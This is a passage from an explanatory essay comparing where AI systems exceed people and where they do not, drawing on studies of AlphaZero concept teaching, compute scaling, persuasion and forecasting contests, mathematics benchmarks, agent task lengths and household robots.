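For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They treated a concept as a list of weights, v, on the units of the program's neural network. If z⁺ is the units' activity at some point in the preferred line and z⁻ the activity at the same point in a rejected one, the weights had to satisfy

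v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. In other words, the concept had to be at least as strongly present throughout the line that AlphaZero chose. Among all the weights that met this condition, the researchers took the simplest, which use few units. They reversed the condition for plans whose purpose is to avoid something.

This produced many candidates, most of them useless or already known. Schut and colleagues first kept only the concepts they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time on positions showing the concept. They trained the earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on new ones. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns of network activity from human games could account for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games. Fewer than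 2% of the candidates survived both stages.

Four grandmasters took part in the final test. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried to find the best move in four positions for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions, but no names or explanations for the concepts. Finally, they tried new positions involving the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

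| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the practice positions, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero's line moved it two squares further, to provoke a pawn advance, before retreating it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn advance looks harmless, but it weakens the king's defences just enough for White to sacrifice the queen later and come out ahead. Without the advance, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's four moves for this concept before the lesson and two of them after it.

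The results are encouraging but not strong. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which seems too small. By the usual calculation, gains and losses of whole puzzles in that pattern give a standard error of at least 0.3. If it is 0.3, the average gain would still be more than twice its standard error, but much less certain than reported.

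The experiment also had no comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, so the players may have learned only to expect a surprising answer. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players who look for unusual ideas for a living would be less susceptible to it. They also say the second set of puzzles may have differed in difficulty from the first, and call the experiment a proof of concept.

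Even so, it is the best evidence here that people can learn some of the ideas behind a machine's advantage. One player who had found none of the moves found five after a short lesson with no verbal explanation. Players might have learned more from a longer course that let them try other moves against the program.

The experiment can't show that people could learn all of AlphaZero's ideas. The researchers chose concepts that were easy to teach to another program, and looked only for ones that a simple set of weights could represent. Any idea too complicated for that would never have reached the grandmasters. Neither the discarded concepts nor the five on which nobody improved are evidence of unlearnable ideas. Many of the discarded ones applied to only one position or were already familiar, and the lessons on the other five may have been too short or poorly taught.

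The 2023 version of the paper also distinguishes AlphaZero's knowledge from its computing power, and notes that people can acquire only the knowledge. A grandmaster who had learned all of AlphaZero's concepts would still calculate far fewer lines before choosing a move.

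## Where AI systems exceed people and where they do not

A game-playing program can practise against itself for the equivalent of many human lifetimes. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that people's limits shape their intelligence. People have to learn everything they know in less than a million hours, using a single brain with fixed computing power, and they cannot copy what they know directly into someone else's brain.

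Griffiths traces familiar human abilities to these limits. People learn from a few examples because they can't wait for thousands, and they teach and write because they can't share memories directly. They also break problems into parts that one brain can handle. Any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, but the shortest solutions follow little pattern, so a machine has to look them up in a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers instead work toward subgoals, such as completing one side. They take about 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet.

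Machines have much looser limits than people. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on more than 400 billion tokens of text. Someone talking without a break at 150 words a minute would need about 5,000 years to say that many words. Engineers can also copy what one machine has learned to any number of others. Griffiths concludes that AI systems may have a different "flavor" of intelligence than people do, because the two solve different problems.

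A machine with different limits can still be better at a particular task, as the 20-move solutions show. Griffiths's account suggests that machines should have the largest advantage where they can produce their own practice material and where more computing power helps. It also suggests that they should be more like people where data are scarce for everyone, as in cosmology.

### What more computing power buys

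Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured how much computing power has helped in several fields. They compared the performance of programs over several decades with the computing power behind them, and fitted the formula

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power).

Each tenfold increase in computing power then brings the same gain, b, so steady progress takes exponential growth in computing.

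| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share of variation in performance that goes with computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Error smaller by 0.33 °F | 94% |

How much such a gain matters depends on the task. In chess, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

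counting a draw as half a win. A tenfold advantage in computing power is therefore worth an expected score of about 80%, and a hundredfold advantage about 94%. In weather forecasting, a hundredfold increase reduces the typical error by only about two-thirds of a degree. Logarithmic returns can look poor on a thermometer and still decide almost every game against a rival.

The shares in the table probably overstate the contribution of computing power, because programmers were also finding better methods during those years. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a study which found that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue reached that level several years later, using far more computing power.

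On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples, better models and cheaper hardware have raised the scores of reasoning models more than giving one model far more computing did. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in one setting and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, a gain of about 5 percentage points for each tenfold increase. In 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a Google model scored 98% at 52 cents a puzzle. The o3 preview had cost at least $20 a puzzle even in its cheaper setting.

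### A ceiling that someone predicted

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that most tasks are like chess. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they say machines far outplay people at chess because people are slow, and that speed matters in few real-world tasks. In many other tasks, they believe people already do nearly as well as possible, given the role of chance.

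They then predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The trained people they have in mind preferably work in teams and may use simple automated tools.

This applies the ceiling reading to two particular skills, so it is much easier to test than a claim about intelligence in general. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their predictions are not fully precise, because it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience. Some researchers measure persuasion by whether people give up a small bonus to charity, but Narayanan and Kapoor say in advance that this would not convince them, because people often donate anyway.

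### Debaters and canvassers against AI

The best test of persuasion so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, a preprint from June 2026 that has since been revised. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI system that argued for the policy, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

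The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and they had good reason to try hard. They chose the policies themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The best performer in most groups won £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
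| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. Across the first two experiments, the AI's average was above the estimate for every individual persuader.

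The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote replies averaging 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, those who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

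This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed is irrelevant to most tasks. Much of the persuasion in these conversations depended on how many facts someone could type, even though persuasion seems like a matter of judgement and rapport. The AI surpassed people by being faster, and there was no sign that it had arguments nobody could follow.

The experiment's rules made human slowness matter more, because nobody could paste in text and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A team of debaters with a file of prepared paragraphs might have done much better, and such a team is closer to the opponent Narayanan and Kapoor described.

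In another experiment, 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. Each listener could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence.

Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

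These experiments are strong evidence that expert persuaders are not near a ceiling in text conversations with strangers. They don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's exact prediction, because changing one's mind about a policy isn't acting against self-interest, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted tests like a £1 donation. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, says their predictions have already been falsified or soon will be. For persuasion, that claim is fair when applied to their general argument about a human ceiling, but it goes too far when applied to their exact prediction.

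### Forecasting world events

AI systems have caught up more gradually at forecasting. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with the public and with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the median member of the public once ranked second on this test, behind the superforecasters. A year later, in October 2025, the public had fallen to 22nd because AI models had passed it.

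Professional forecasters kept their lead for longer. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that they were still ahead and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. By July, several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

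An AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that hundreds of entrants had predicted events such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. AI systems also came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, working alone in Texas, built the winning system and estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His system beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

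A single win is weak evidence, because chance has a large effect on forecasting scores. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose each event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who always says 70% will average 0.21, and one who always says 80% will average 0.22. They would need to answer about 340 independent questions before the better forecaster's expected lead was twice its standard error. For the same reason, "statistically indistinguishable" can mean that two forecasters are equally good or that there are too few questions to tell them apart.

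The Cup's human entrants were also not necessarily the best in the world, and its questions covered no more than about the next four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the AI forecasting companies, compares such results to exhibition matches. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* made a similar point about ForecastBench in March, when most of the questions with known answers were short-term. Good Judgment sells the services of superforecasters, so it has a financial interest here, but the objection is reasonable.

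Speed again explains much of what AI systems do well. According to Telling the Future, an AI system can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week. For one question, a system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes another that read 16 websites in two minutes and, within five minutes, estimated a 7% chance that Americans would have half as many respiratory infections by 2040. People often rely on judgement because they don't have time for such research, so a machine can make up for weaker judgement by doing more research.

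In November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported that AI systems equalled or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, but the experts its author spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts. A conditional forecast says how one event would change the chances of another, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. These are often the forecasts a government needs when choosing a policy.

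Whether machines will become much better forecasters than people depends on how much of the remaining error is due to chance. Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday, expects them to be only slightly better. In a 2010 study, he and his colleagues found that prediction markets were barely more accurate than very simple statistical models at forecasting film revenues and the results of American football and baseball games. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues work hard to keep their games unpredictable, for example by limiting what teams can spend on players. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters.

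The forecasting results so far are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Machines seem to be about as good as top forecasters, perhaps slightly better, but nobody has shown that they have a large lead over trained teams. If they stop improving at forecasting around this level but keep improving at other tasks, that would be good evidence of a ceiling.

Even then, the ceiling might apply only to forecasting. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Reeves compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. A superintelligence could not reliably beat a child at Candy Land, but that is no evidence of how well it would play chess. He expects machines to become far better than people in most fields.

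### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

AI systems have made very large gains in mathematics, where chance plays no part in whether a proof is correct. FrontierMath is a set of original problems from Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest, research-level part. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best AI system scored about 5% on the initial 50 Tier 4 problems in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the tier. It later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

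The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and the later score is on a corrected set of 43 problems. But the corrections can't plausibly explain most of the rise from 5% to 97.6%.

As Griffiths's account suggests, mathematics suits machines because they can try an enormous number of solutions and a program can check many of the answers. They therefore don't have to wait for more data from the world.

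People should have a bigger advantage when they have to learn something new from little experience. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best AI system scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

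Those results come from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that included OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its working text. Russell and Subramanian's distinction between a machine and the program that runs on it applies here, because a model's score on one harness may be well below what it can do with better software. But people don't need special software to learn these games, so the standard harness gives the fairer comparison. On that measure, people were still ahead in September.

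But the human lead shrank quickly. Developers may have trained their systems on similar games, in which case the scores would overstate how well the systems learn something new. Even so, within six months the March results were no longer good evidence of a lasting human advantage.

### Research and long jobs

A FrontierMath problem comes with a clear question and a definite answer. A researcher also has to decide what would count as a good answer and notice when an approach isn't working. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers judged the agents' results and rejected both. Another run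 on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

Two cases can't establish how often agents fail, and the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way. Stronger models have come out since. But the result fits a pattern in which machines do better on tasks whose answers software can check. The claimed refutations of the exponential time hypothesis in October are impressive results of that kind.

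Long jobs are also hard because there are more chances to make a mistake. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put that length at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the longest its tasks can measure reliably.

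People cannot leave a system unsupervised if it succeeds only half the time. Suppose the risk of a mistake that ruins the task is the same in every hour of work. A system that completes half of all 16-hour tasks would then complete 80% of 5-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Real agents can do better if they notice and correct their mistakes, and people given 16-hour tasks also fail sometimes. Still, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

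Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize this kind of reliability more in their later writing. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor et al. (2025) expect AI to reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028 but to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029, because rare and unusual errors are hard to eliminate. The FrontierMath result fits the first expectation, and it is too early to judge the second.

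Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also warn that impressive demonstrations can hide human help. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan examined the claim with colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long, and that Google had released neither the code nor a record of the run, so nobody outside could check whether the agents had copied existing software. Yet they accept that the demonstration adds to growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some tasks without getting stuck.

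### Robots in unfamiliar homes

None of these tasks requires a body, so they can't test the embodied reading (that the human mind is close to the best possible for acting in the physical world). Housework is a better test. In an unfamiliar kitchen, an adult can usually find the sink, open the drawers and put things away without breaking them.

In *π0.5* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested whether a robot could do the same. The company trained an AI model on many kinds of data, including about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes, then sent robots to clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. The robots could put dishes in a sink, put clothes in a laundry basket and tidy a bed. But they had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and an arm could block a robot's view of the spill it was supposed to wipe. Sometimes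 a robot opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away.

Most adults would find these jobs easy, so people were clearly ahead of this robot. The test dates from April 2025, and later robots may be much better. The robot did better as its training data covered more homes. With about 100 homes, it did roughly as well in new homes as a version trained in the test homes. This suggests that lack of experience was a large part of the problem.

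Self-driving systems have far more practice at driving than household robots have at cleaning, but they can still make strange errors. Reeves writes in AGI Friday that his family's Tesla backed itself into a bright yellow concrete pillar within its first 5,000 miles. A single accident can't show how often such errors happen, and Reeves still believes the car is safer than a human driver in good weather, except when parking.

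Griffiths's account would predict the human lead in physical tasks, since a robot has to collect much of its experience in real time. Griffiths also suggests that we can think of evolution as having trained the human mind on a much larger set of data before a person is born. Neither point shows that a human mind is the best design for controlling a body, especially as engineers can copy one robot's experience to every other robot of the same kind.
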